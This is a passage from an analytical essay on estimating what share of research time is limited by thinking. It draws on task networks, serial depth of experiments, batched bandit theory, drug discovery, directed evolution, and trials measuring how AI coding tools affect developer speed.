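The project's original plan is often a poor source for the network. Actual events never follow a schedule exactly, according to the Navy's report. The plan for DuPont's chemical plant changed by about 40% within a few months, after the design changed and the company decided to do work in-house that it had meant to contract out. The first plan for Cho's warehouse project missed some dependencies that he found by tracing which information each task needed.

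Dated records are a better starting point than vague milestones. Laboratory notebooks, purchase orders, instrument bookings and saved versions of files show when most tasks started and ended. The Navy found that milestone labels such as "evaluate" and "test" left a lot of room for choosing the completion date, and that the Navy and its contractors sometimes understood the same milestone differently.

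People who worked on the project can supply the missing information. In *Assessment of Rework Probabilities for Simulating Product Development Processes*, Yassine, Whitney and Zambito (2001) studied the development of car hoods at Ford this way. They combined historical data with 15 interviews, each 45 to 90 minutes long, with 10 people from design, manufacturing, assembly and other departments. They asked what each task needed before it could be done, how long it took, how long it took to redo, and how likely its result was to change. From the interviews they built a network of 43 tasks with five loops.

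Ford's records often covered groups of tasks rather than individual ones. When the researchers asked how long it took to work out an initial scheme for attaching the hood, the answers ranged from 2 days to 20. Further questions showed that it normally took 2 days when engineers reused a proven scheme, and 20 in the rare case that they needed an entirely new one. Someone measuring a single finished project should ask which of these happened.

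The engineers were uncomfortable estimating the probability of rework, and their answers for the same task varied widely. Yassine and colleagues instead asked them to rate, from 1 to 3, how likely a piece of information was to change and how sensitive the next task was to changes. The researchers multiplied the two ratings and converted the product into a probability, adjusting the conversion until the simulated project took about 1,000 days on average, the known length of a typical hood project. This gave a 52% chance of rework for the highest product, 9, and 17% for a product of 3. They then asked the engineers whether these probabilities seemed reasonable.

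Without rework, the simulated hood development took 700 days, so rework loops accounted for about 30% of the 1,000 days. Yassine and colleagues scaled the figures to protect confidential data, but the proportions should still hold. They tuned the model to fit the 1,000 days, so the match is not evidence for the model. The 700 days depends on the durations people gave in interviews. If some of those already included rework, the loops took up more than 30% of the time.

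A finished project doesn't need rework probabilities, because the measurer can enter each round as a separate task. If the team built three prototypes, the network contains three prototypes and three tests in a row, with no loops. Tasks that partly overlapped also need splitting. If a scientist began analysing data while the experiment was still running, the measurer enters the early analysis as one task and the rest as another that waits for the experiment to end.

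For each task, Kelley and Walker asked which other tasks had to come immediately before it, which came immediately after and which could run at the same time. Once a project is finished, its dates can be used to check the answers. If a task began before its supposed predecessor finished, the dependency was partial or didn't exist. The longest path through the network should also match the project's actual length. If the path comes to 20 weeks and the project took 25, the network is missing a task, a link or some queue time.

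Dates alone can't prove that one task depended on another, because tasks may follow each other by chance or habit. The dependencies between physical tasks need the most care, because if thinking were instantaneous, the project would take as long as its longest chain of physical work and waiting.

Suppose the pump project's 15 weeks of fabrication were 9 weeks for the housing followed by 6 for the rotor. If the workshop had only one suitable machine, the rotor would have had to wait for it however fast anyone thought, and the share stays at 20%. If a second machine was free, and the rotor waited because the designers hadn't yet chosen the pump's speed, instantaneous thinking would have let the workshop make both parts at once. The project would then have taken 14 weeks, 9 for fabrication and 5 for testing, and the share would be 44%. The workshop's dates are the same in both cases, so the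 measurer has to ask the machinist why the rotor waited. If nobody remembers, the result is a range from 20% to 44%.

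## Counting experiments that must wait for earlier results

In a finished project's network, the links between experiments usually matter most. The serial depth, which is the number of experiments in the longest chain of such links, sets a floor on the project's length:

shortest duration = serial depth × (cycle time − thinking time per cycle)

The biologist's cycle takes 10 days, 2 of them spent thinking, so a project with five experiments that must run one after another takes 50 days. Instantaneous thinking would cut that to 40. If the cycles differ in length, the measurer adds up the lengths along the chain.

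Reducing the depth can save more time than thinking faster. If the biologist could reach the same answer with three experiments in a row, she would need only 30 days, so it matters whether all five had to run one after another.

### Needed, or only run later

Dates alone can't show whether one experiment depended on another. The second didn't need the first if the team would have run it the same way whatever the first had shown.

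Troubleshooting tests that seem to need to run one after another can often run at the same time. Malina's *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes cell cultures that fail to grow, perhaps because the medium was badly prepared or an ingredient was added at the wrong time. Finding the cause can take several tests, each lasting several days and ruling out one possibility. With six possible causes and three days per test, that takes up to 18 days. Running six flasks at once, each with a different possible cause corrected, takes 3 days. The parallel version fails if there are two faults, because no single correction would make the cells grow. It also can't test a cause that nobody has thought of yet.

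A real dependence between experiments is easier to see when one makes the material for the next. In *Engineering better biomass-degrading ability into a GH11 xylanase*, researchers improved an enzyme that breaks down plant matter. They mutated its gene at random, picked the best variant and mutated that one again, for three rounds. They couldn't make all the mutations at once because, in preliminary work, more than 10 mutations per thousand DNA letters had left over 70% of the variants inactive.

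Even here the dependence was weaker than it looks. The first round's winner had two mutations that made cells produce about twice as much protein but did not change the protein itself. The researchers could probably have searched for better proteins from the original gene during the first round and added those two mutations later.

The choice of method can also make one experiment wait for another. In *Primary and promiscuous functions coexist during evolutionary innovation*, one position in a protein changed from the amino acid glycine to aspartate and then to asparagine. Random mutation mostly changes one DNA letter at a time, and none of the three starting versions of the gene was a single change away from asparagine, so aspartate had to come first. A laboratory could have skipped aspartate by ordering a synthetic gene with asparagine already in place, if someone had thought of asparagine.

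### Trading depth for parallel tests

Suppose an engineer wants to know the pressure at which a pipe joint starts to leak. It lies between 0 and 1,000 bar, and she wants to narrow it to a 1-bar interval. A test at any pressure shows whether the threshold is higher or lower.

If she runs one test at a time, she tests the middle of the remaining range, which halves it. Ten halvings can separate 1,024 (2¹⁰) intervals, so she needs 10 rounds. If she runs k evenly spaced tests at once, each round divides the range into k + 1 parts, and r rounds can separate (k + 1)^r intervals. The table assumes that each round takes 10 days, including 2 days of thinking, no matter how many joints she tests.

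| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Days | Days with instantaneous thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 30 | 24 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 20 | 16 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 10 | 8 |

The thinking-limited share is 20% in every row, although the first version of the project takes ten times as long as the last. Going from 10 rounds to 3 requires 17 more tests and saves 70 days. Going from 3 rounds to 2 requires another 35 tests and saves 10 days, and going from 2 to 1 requires another 937 tests and saves another 10 days. Most laboratories would probably stop at two or three rounds.

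These figures depend on the intervals being in order and on every test giving the right result. If she had 1,000 unrelated sealants and only one worked, each failure would rule out only the sealant tested. Testing one at a time, she would need about 500 tests on average to find it, which is only about 500 fewer than testing them all. The depth of such a search is 1 if she has the equipment to test them all at once, and up to 999 if she can test only one at a time. Depth therefore describes how a particular team ran a project with the equipment it had.

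### What theory says about noisy tests

Most real measurements are noisy. Mathematicians study how to test noisy options with a model called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each option has an unknown average payoff, and each trial gives that average plus random error. In the batched version, the experimenter plans a group of trials and sees none of the results until the whole group is finished.

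One aim is to lose as little as possible during the testing. For a clinical trial this means giving few patients the worse treatment. The loss compared with always choosing the best option is called regret. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that with K options, T trials and M batches, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

√K × T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

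apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent falls quickly towards one half, its value when the experimenter sees every result at once. For a million trials, the part that depends on T comes to:

| Batches | Exponent | T to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1/2 | about 1,000 |

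The formula leaves out factors that could be larger than the differences between the last few rows, so four batches are roughly as good as a million by this measure. In general, the number of batches needs to grow only as log log T. Letting the experimenter choose each batch's size after seeing earlier results hardly helps.

A stricter standard requires low regret on each problem, including easy ones. Gao and colleagues showed that a number of batches proportional to log T is enough to meet it, and that at least about log T / log log T are necessary. For a million trials these are about 14 and 5, before multiplying by constants that the theory doesn't specify. Beyond some multiple of log T, extra batches reduce regret by no more than a constant factor, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019). Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, reached similar regret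 with an average number of batches that grows only with log log T on any given problem, and their method doesn't require T to be known in advance. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes that a limit on batches matters only when it is well below log T, as it often is in clinical trials.

One or two batches are too few to meet the strict standard. The proof in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) relies on the experimenter having to plan the first batch without knowing how far apart the options are. A batch large enough to distinguish close options wastes trials when the options are far apart.

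The same problem arises when the aim is only to identify the best option. If the difference between two options is half as large, telling them apart takes four times as many trials. Suppose a team might need anything from 100 trials to a million. If it checked its results after 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 trials, it would need at most five batches and use at most ten times as many trials as necessary. If it doubled the total each time, it would use at most twice as many trials as necessary but might need 15 batches.

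Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, proved that for any method that uses trials efficiently, the number of batches must grow almost in proportion to the logarithm of the range of possible difficulty. Their method needs at most five batches if the team already knows the difficulty. An earlier method by other researchers always uses three, but it guarantees an efficient number of trials only as the permitted chance of error approaches zero. *PAC Best Arm Identification Under a Deadline* (2021) likewise describes adjusting to a problem's difficulty as the main advantage of adapting.

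Laboratories working together also need to share results only a few times. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (2019) gives a method for K agents to find the best option nearly K times faster than one agent, apart from logarithmic factors, while exchanging results about ln K times. For 1,000 laboratories, that is about seven exchanges.

All these results assume that the options are listed from the start, that their averages don't change and that a large batch takes no longer than a small one. Most count only the number of trials. *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration* (2026) also counts how many settings each measurement covers, which is closer to a laboratory where a bigger test costs more.

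The assumption that research breaks most often is that the list of options is fixed. A chemist may invent the next compound in response to the last result, and the theorems don't limit how long a chain like that can be. They do suggest that if a log shows 40 rounds of choosing from the same list, the team worked serially mainly because it lacked capacity or was used to working that way.

### Counting from notebooks, run logs and patents

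To find the depth of a finished project, the measurer can go through its records like this:

1. List each experiment with the date when someone settled its design and the date when someone first read its result. Notebooks usually give the reasons for a design, and run logs give exact times and settings.
2. For each experiment, write down what it took from earlier ones, such as a starting material, a dose or the discovery of a fault.
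3. Delete any link in which the later design was settled before the earlier result arrived.
4. Ask the team whether a different result would have changed the later experiment. Mark the link as uncertain if nobody knows.
5. Give each experiment a depth of 1 plus the largest depth among the experiments it needed. An experiment that needed none has a depth of 1.
6. Repeat the count without the uncertain links, and report both numbers.

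Here is a made-up project to find a recipe for an adhesive, with experiments of two weeks each.

| Experiment | Weeks | Needed the result of | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Compare ten additives | 0–2 | – | 1 |
| B. Compare ten curing temperatures | 2–4 | – | 1 |
| C. Vary the dose of the best additive | 4–6 | A | 2 |
| D. Combine the best dose and temperature | 6–8 | B, C | 3 |
| E. Age the final recipe | 8–10 | D | 4 |

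The team ran five experiments in a row, but the depth is 4 because B was waiting only for the oven, not for an earlier result. A second oven would have cut the project from 10 weeks to 8. Testing all ten additives at five doses each would have merged A and C and cut the depth to 3, but it would have required 50 samples in one batch.

Patents are a poorer source. They can list many compounds with test results, but the numbering needn't follow the order in which chemists made them. Chemists may have designed one of two similar compounds from the other, or made both in the same week. A filing date shows only that the work existed by then. A series of filings can help to check a notebook, but a patent alone rarely gives a reliable depth.

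### Cycles in drug chemistry

Medicinal chemists improve a promising compound by designing variants, making them, testing them and analysing the results, then starting again. According to *Query Matters*, a new compound takes about six reaction steps on average, and one day per step is a significant underestimate. Tests inside a large company typically give results within a week. Making and testing a compound therefore takes at least about 13 days (six for making, seven for testing), so at most 28 cycles fit into a year if each waits for the previous one's results.

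*Digital Alchemy* reports that traditional methods can need dozens of cycles over several months. Two dozen cycles of 13 days would take more than ten months, so the figures are consistent only if the cycles overlapped or were unusually short. Overlap seems likely, since a chemist can start on the next compound while waiting for test results on the last. A cycle count like this measures the amount of work and may greatly exceed the serial depth.

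*Phenotypic Drug Discovery for Human African Trypanosomiasis* describes a drug programme for sleeping sickness that allows a rougher estimate. Over six years, three chemists made 1,539 variants of 11 starting compounds, or about 140 per starting compound. Because there were so few chemists, they generally worked on only two or three series at a time. An average series would then have lasted 1.1 to 1.6 years, enough for roughly 30 to 45 cycles of 13 days. That is an upper limit on the average series' depth, which was probably a good deal lower.

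Eleven teams working at once might have finished in less than two years, unless lessons from the early series guided the later ones. The work therefore took six years mostly because of the limited number of chemists. Faster thinking would have sped up only design and analysis, since the chemists still had to make the compounds.

Within a series, the chemists changed one region of a molecule at a time and then combined the improvements. If the effects of the changes add up, this work needs only two cycles, one to try changes in every region and one to combine the best. It needs more when a change that helps on its own makes the molecule worse in combination with others. For most series, they focused on killing the parasite before studying how the body handles the drug. Testing both from the beginning would have cost more per compound but might have saved cycles.

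Project durations can't replace such a count. In *Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises*, four companies had finished improving their lead compound. One took less than a year, one took one to two years, and two took two to four years. About 110 cycles of 13 days fit in four years, but the survey doesn't show how many cycles the companies ran or how long they waited for money or staff.

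### Rounds of directed evolution

The xylanase researchers used directed evolution, a laboratory method in which each round starts from the variants selected in the previous round. In the classical version described in *Protein engineering*, scientists mutate a gene in a test tube, insert the variants into carrier DNA, put that DNA into cells and select the best. In Harvard Magazine's *Evolution unleashed*, the chemist David Liu says that a round takes about a week, so 100 rounds take two years and 1,000 would take two decades.

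Liu's laboratory developed a continuous version, called PACE, in 2011. The researchers put the gene into a virus that infects bacteria, and changed the bacteria so that the virus can reproduce only if the gene does what they want. Mutation and selection then continue without anyone handling the samples. According to the article, the rate is 1,000 rounds in six weeks, or about one per hour, which is about 170 times as fast as one per week. At that rate, 100 rounds take about four days.

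The chain has the same number of rounds, but each is far shorter. Thinking done before the run produced an experiment that needs no researcher between rounds, which removed nearly all of the world-limited time.

Liu's group and Monsanto achieved the same rate in practice when they changed a natural insecticide so that it would kill caterpillars that had become resistant to it. This took 22 days and about 500 generations, which the article equates with a decade of conventional work. That probably overstates the time saved, because a scientist who screens many variants and keeps only the best may make more progress in one round than the virus does in one generation. The 22 days also appear to leave out the time needed to build the selection system, and the method works only if scientists can tie the activity they want to the virus's survival. *Integrating Computational Design and Experimental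 Approaches for Next-Generation Biologics* says, more modestly, that hundreds of rounds take days or weeks instead of months.

*Phage-assisted evolution of allosteric protein switches* used a semi-manual process to put six pools of virus through five cycles of mutation and selection in 10 days. A run log would contain 30 entries, but the depth is 5 because the pools ran in parallel. Each cycle included two overnight cultures, so faster thinking would have saved almost no time.

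Directed evolution also allows the same trade as the pipe joint. *Bayesian optimization with evolutionary and structure-based regularization for directed protein evolution* contrasts changing one position at a time with changing several at once and recombining the results. At each position in a protein, scientists can replace the existing building block with any of 19 others. For five positions, the choices are roughly these:

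| Approach | Rounds | Variants to test |
|---|---|---|
| Improve one position, keep the winner, move to the next | 5 | 95 |
| Test every single change at once, then combine the winners | 2 | 96 |
| Test every combination at once | 1 | 3.2 million |

The two-round approach works only if the positions don't affect one another. *Primary and promiscuous functions coexist during evolutionary innovation* reports two mutations that did, although the study could detect such interactions in only a minority of cases. Liu's group found a combination of mutations that had to be in place before a very beneficial one could arise. In such cases, the rounds must follow one another unless someone can test a very large number of combinations or predict the good ones.

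### Three claims about the serial part of science

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses serial dependence to explain why he predicts that powerful AI will speed up biology tenfold rather than a hundredfold. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a few people make many of them and some could have come years earlier. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, but he believes that many, perhaps most, are independent, so scientists could pursue them in parallel.

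His limit comes from the experiments, which take a certain time and which researchers have to repeat a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both mean a speedup of at least 100 times, but the second leaves time for a longer chain of experiments. Malina puts a full cycle of a drug experiment in mice at two to four weeks or more, so at most 13 to 26 cycles fit into a year. A discovery that needs 40 cycles in a row can't happen in a year, however many laboratories work on it, but it could happen in five.

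The argument is sound but incomplete, because Amodei doesn't count how many discoveries are independent or how many successive experiments each one required. His example of a late discovery is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known of the natural system in bacteria since the 1980s, but he notes that another 25 years passed before anyone realised it could edit genes. Some of that time went on experiments that depended on earlier results. Biologists showed only in 2007 that the system protects bacteria against viruses, and they then had to work out how it finds its target. Counting these successive experiments would show how much of the 25 years was spent waiting for an idea.

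McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* (November 2024) replied that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because it limits how many ideas scientists can test. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which does the copying, divides about every 20 minutes at best, while human cells divide about once a day. McCarty suggests breeding faster bacteria or switching to a species that doubles every 9.4 minutes.

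McCarty's figures support the claim that single experiments are slow, but not all his remedies would shorten a project. Growing a billion bacteria from one takes 30 doublings, or 10 hours for *E. coli* and under 5 for the faster species. If the bacteria grow overnight, the faster species saves time only if a person or robot is there to start the next step. He estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast would take a day or two off an experiment. Over ten week-long rounds done one after another, that would save 10 to 20 days out of 70.

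He also argues that making a common method 10% faster could save the more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States millions of hours a year. That works out to a few hours each. The change would save working time, but it would shorten a project only if the hours saved were on its critical path.

McCarty notes that Amodei also sees slow experiments as a major bottleneck, so they disagree less than their essays might suggest. Amodei predicts how many discoveries a whole field will make, while McCarty describes how long one experiment takes. They disagree mainly about what has to come first, since McCarty thinks biology needs faster experiments and better data before AI can reach its full potential there. Neither says how many experiments in a typical discovery must be done one after another, which would show how far parallel work could make up for slow experiments.

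*The Novelty Bottleneck* (March 2026) argues instead that the serial part is insight, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the previous one. It assumes that a tenth of scientific labour is serial insight, which limits the speedup to tenfold. That matches Amodei's prediction, but the match isn't evidence, because the limit follows from the assumed split. If a fifth of the labour were serial, the limit would be fivefold, and if a twentieth were, it would be 20-fold.

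The routine 90% also includes running assays and screening compounds, although the paper explicitly leaves physical waiting out of its model. If those experiments took as long as they do now and only the insight, the other 10%, became instantaneous, the project would go 1.11 times as fast.

The serial chain doesn't follow from the paper's mathematics either. One of its five assumptions is that decisions are roughly independent, and its model of organisations divides human work among as many as 100 people to finish sooner. Neither would be possible if every insight had to wait for the previous one. The paper does say that a system thinking 100 times faster could compress a year of insights into a few days, so faster thinking would remove its serial part. The chains in Amodei's and McCarty's essays are made of experiments, and faster thinking can't shorten them unless it changes which experiments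 people run.

### How prediction removes rounds

Suppose that before testing any pipe joints, the engineer calculates that the leak will start within a particular 30-bar band. The leak could start in any of the band's 30 one-bar intervals, below the band, or above it, which makes 32 possible answers. Five tests, run one after another, can tell them apart. She finishes in 50 days instead of 100 if the calculation is right, and she finds out if it is wrong.

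The thinking-limited share of the original project was 20%, yet better thinking saved 50%, and 40 of the 50 days saved were world-limited.

If the prediction is wrong and the band was in the middle of the range, she knows after five rounds which side of the band the threshold is on. About 485 intervals remain, which take nine more rounds, for a total of 14 instead of 10. The calculation therefore saves time on average if it is right more than about 44% of the time.

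Protein engineers already use predictions in this way. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* describes using a model to choose which variants to test next at five interacting positions in an enzyme, where the two-round shortcut fails. Three laboratory rounds raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%. The evidence that the method can beat ordinary directed evolution comes from simulations on existing data, so the number of rounds saved on this enzyme is uncertain.

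Predictions also help to fill a batch. After an exploration round, *Enhanced Sequence-Activity Mapping and Evolution of Artificial Metalloenzymes by Active Learning* used a model to choose 720 enzyme variants that were rated highly but differed from one another, in case the model's top predictions were wrong. One large, varied batch can replace several rounds of testing close relatives of the best variant so far.

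Sometimes a prediction replaces an experiment. Malina's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so some shapes no longer have to be determined in the laboratory. He argues that predicting whether a given cell will produce a given protein would also be valuable, because testing this takes weeks. A team that doubts a prediction still has to run the experiment.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, treat research as a search through questions, ideas, designs and tests, which prediction can narrow. Their model multiplies the productivities of these four stages to get scientific productivity, so doubling any one of them doubles the output. This suits a field with many separate projects, but it doesn't describe how long one project takes, because better designs shorten a project only if they remove a round of experiments or make one shorter.

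### Dead ends

McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project in his laboratory that kept failing. After six months, the team discovered that a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A paper on the finished project could describe the working method in a paragraph. If the project took two years, someone reconstructing the chain of experiments from the paper would account for only 18 months.

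Smaller omissions are common too. The xylanase paper describes three rounds of evolution, but the design of all three depended on preliminary work on how many mutations the enzyme could tolerate. Counting that work gives a depth of 4. The paper mentions it in a single sentence, and another paper might have left it out.

Published accounts can also make a project look deeper than it was, because authors tend to present experiments as if each followed from the last, even if they ran several at once. The two errors may partly cancel in some projects but not in others, so a depth taken from a paper may be too low or too high.

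The best check uses a project that has both a paper and a complete notebook. The measurer counts the depth in each and asks the team about experiments that appear in neither, such as a failed trial recorded only in an email. If the depth is 4 in the paper and 9 in the notebook, the 9 describes how long the project had to take as the team ran it. The 4 is closer to what a team would need if it already knew which approaches failed.

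## Checking estimates against cases where one kind of work changed speed

Time logs, task networks and notebooks estimate the share of work limited by thinking by adding up pieces, so one missed wait or misjudged dependency can distort the total. Cases where only one kind of work changed speed provide an independent check. If a laboratory halves the time it spends on analysis and its projects take almost as long as before, analysis can't have been holding them up much.

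### Solving for f

Suppose an activity becomes s times faster and the whole project becomes S times faster as a result. Solving the speedup formula for f gives

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

f is the share of the project's time saved divided by the share of the activity's time saved. When the biologist thinks ten times faster, her cycle shrinks from 10 days to 8.2. The cycle takes 18% less time and thinking takes 90% less, so f is 0.18/0.9, or 20%.

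The estimate depends on the outcome measured. If the biologist thought ten times faster, she could also complete 2.5 times as many staggered cycles. Putting 2.5 into the formula gives 0.6/0.9, or 67%, which is the share of her working time spent thinking, according to her time sheet. Estimating thinking's share of elapsed time therefore requires measuring how long projects take, not output per person.

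The estimate of f also depends on the size of the speed change. In the pump project, designing a third faster cut the total from 25 weeks to 20, which gives an f of 80%. Designing faster than that saved no more time, so f falls to 40% for a twofold speedup and 22% for a tenfold one. The thinking-limited share is 20%, so extrapolating from a modest speedup can greatly overstate the savings from a large one.

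Small speed changes also magnify errors. An activity that runs 10% faster loses about 9% of its time, so an error of one percentage point in the project's time saving changes the estimate of f by 11 points. With a tenfold speedup, the same error changes the estimate by about 1 point.

### AI coding tools and software releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The developers had adopted autocomplete, which suggests code as they type; interactive agents, which write code while the developer watches; or autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common, and compared how the two developers' weekly output changed over the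 next 30 weeks.

The headline result is that the tools together raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180% and releases (numbered versions for users) by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent,

f = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) = 0.231/0.643 ≈ 0.36

So producing code would account for a bit more than a third of the work of getting software released, though this is only a rough estimate.

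The 180% is an upper figure. It adds separate effects on commits of 36% for autocomplete, 109% for interactive agents and 34% for autonomous agents, and the autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022, long before the others. The 30% covers only autocomplete and interactive agents because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, autonomous agents can't release software directly. Leaving autonomous agents out of the commit figure as well gives an f of 0.39.

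| Tools | Lines of code | Commits | Releases | f, from commits | f, from lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +10.2% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +20.3% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Both added together | +970% | +145% | +30.5% | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The implied share falls by a third or more if one counts lines of code instead of commits. AI agents tend to write wordier code, so lines probably overstate the speedup, but commits don't measure speed either, and nobody timed the coding.

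Random error makes the estimates less certain than the table suggests. The autocomplete effect on releases has a standard error of 4.1 points, so two standard errors either way gives a range for f from about 0.07 to 0.59. The estimates also differ between products. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code made 199% more commits and 29% more releases, which gives an f of 0.34, while users of OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits and almost no extra releases, which gives an f of roughly zero.

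The two effects were also measured on different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues could measure a change in releases only for developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool. For autocomplete, that was 3,522 developers, compared with 14,026 for commits. Developers who release software are probably more active than average, and autocomplete raised commits by only 21% in the more active half of the sample. If commits also rose by 21% among those 3,522, f would be 0.53.

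Even a precise f would not be a share of elapsed time, because the study counted releases per developer per week.

Releases may also have changed. Developers wrote about eight times as many lines per release as before, and if some of those lines were useful features, 1.3 understates the gain. Other evidence in the study suggests that 1.3 overstates it. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from about 79% to 86%. With total use as the outcome, f would be near zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had no attention left for them.

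Finally, coding is only part of the thinking in software work. Reviewing a change, tracking down a fault and deciding whether a program is ready also require thinking, and they stayed closer to human speed. Speeding them up as well could save much more than the 0.36 implies.

### A share that shrinks as the tool improves

Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model that doesn't assume a fixed f. In it, software passes through six layers, from lines of code up to releases, and each layer combines the output of the layer below with human effort. If the layer below produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

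[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the lower layer's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The ordinary speedup formula is the special case where σ is one half. Then ρ is −1 and the expression becomes 1/(θ/A + 1 − θ), with θ in place of f.

The autocomplete data fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so human effort is harder to replace than the ordinary formula assumes.

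| Increase in lower layer's output | Gain with σ = 0.5 | Gain with σ = 0.25 | f that a tester would infer from the σ = 0.25 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.60 | 1.43 | 0.60 |
| 10 times | 3.08 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 4.00 | 1.59 | 0.37 |

A tester who measured the effect of a twofold speedup would infer a share of 0.60 and forecast a maximum gain of 2.5 times, but the gain in this layer could never exceed 1.59 times. The same thing happened with the pump, where fabrication became the limit.

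The model fits two numbers to five data points from one tool, and Demirer and colleagues describe it as highly stylised. It underpredicted the effect of interactive agents on files, commits and requests to merge code by about two-thirds. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents helping directly with those stages of the work, so the bottleneck may move as tools improve.

### Randomised trials with developers

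The developers on GitHub chose when to adopt a tool, and people often do so just as they get busy, so a rise in commits may not be due to the tool. Adopters of Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI, were still making 23% more commits 21 to 30 weeks later. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning AI use at random.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that timed 96 Google engineers on one complex task. Access to three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The tools date from the summer of 2024, and one assigned task may not resemble an engineer's ordinary work.

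METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. The researchers recorded the hours spent and used the forecasts to adjust for differences in task difficulty.

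Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%.

This finding is a reason for caution about asking people how much sooner a project would have ended, as Forethought's interviewers did. These developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged the effect of AI on work they had just finished.

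If AI had doubled the speed of writing code, the formula would give f = (1 − 1.19)/0.5, or −0.38. A share can't be negative, so the tool must have done more than speed up one activity. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and kept 84 hours after discarding unreliable ones. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work.

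A tool that creates work needs another term in the formula:

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f/s + r

where r is the added work as a fraction of the old time. Developers spent about 9% of their time with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. Since the tasks took 1.19 times as long, those two activities come to about 0.15 of the original time. The remaining 1.04 still includes the prompting, so any time that AI saved on writing and searching was too small to pay for the additions.

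The recordings also showed slightly more idle time with AI, but, as with other computer logs, some of it may have been thinking.

Becker and colleagues list many reasons not to generalise from their result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which made it hard for the AI to help. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

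In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both estimates of the time saved unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks for this reason.

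One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer has one such task and ten ordinary 2-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up. The work takes 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the trial measures no saving.

Agents also made hours hard to count, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. The trial was designed to record hours of work, so even an accurate count wouldn't show how much sooner anything finished.

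Both speed changes have to come from the same people using the same tools on the same work. Combining an 18% time saving on coding from a trial with a 1.3-fold increase in releases from the GitHub data would give an f of 0.231/0.18, or 1.28, which would mean that coding took up more than the whole job.

### The laboratory closures of 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed laboratories in 2020, many scientists had to stop bench work but could still read, write and analyze data at home. This looks like a natural experiment on how much of research depends on bench work.

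The differences between fields were in the expected direction. In April 2020, Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 scientists who lead research groups. According to *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, research time fell most in biochemistry, chemistry and chemical engineering, and least in mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics.

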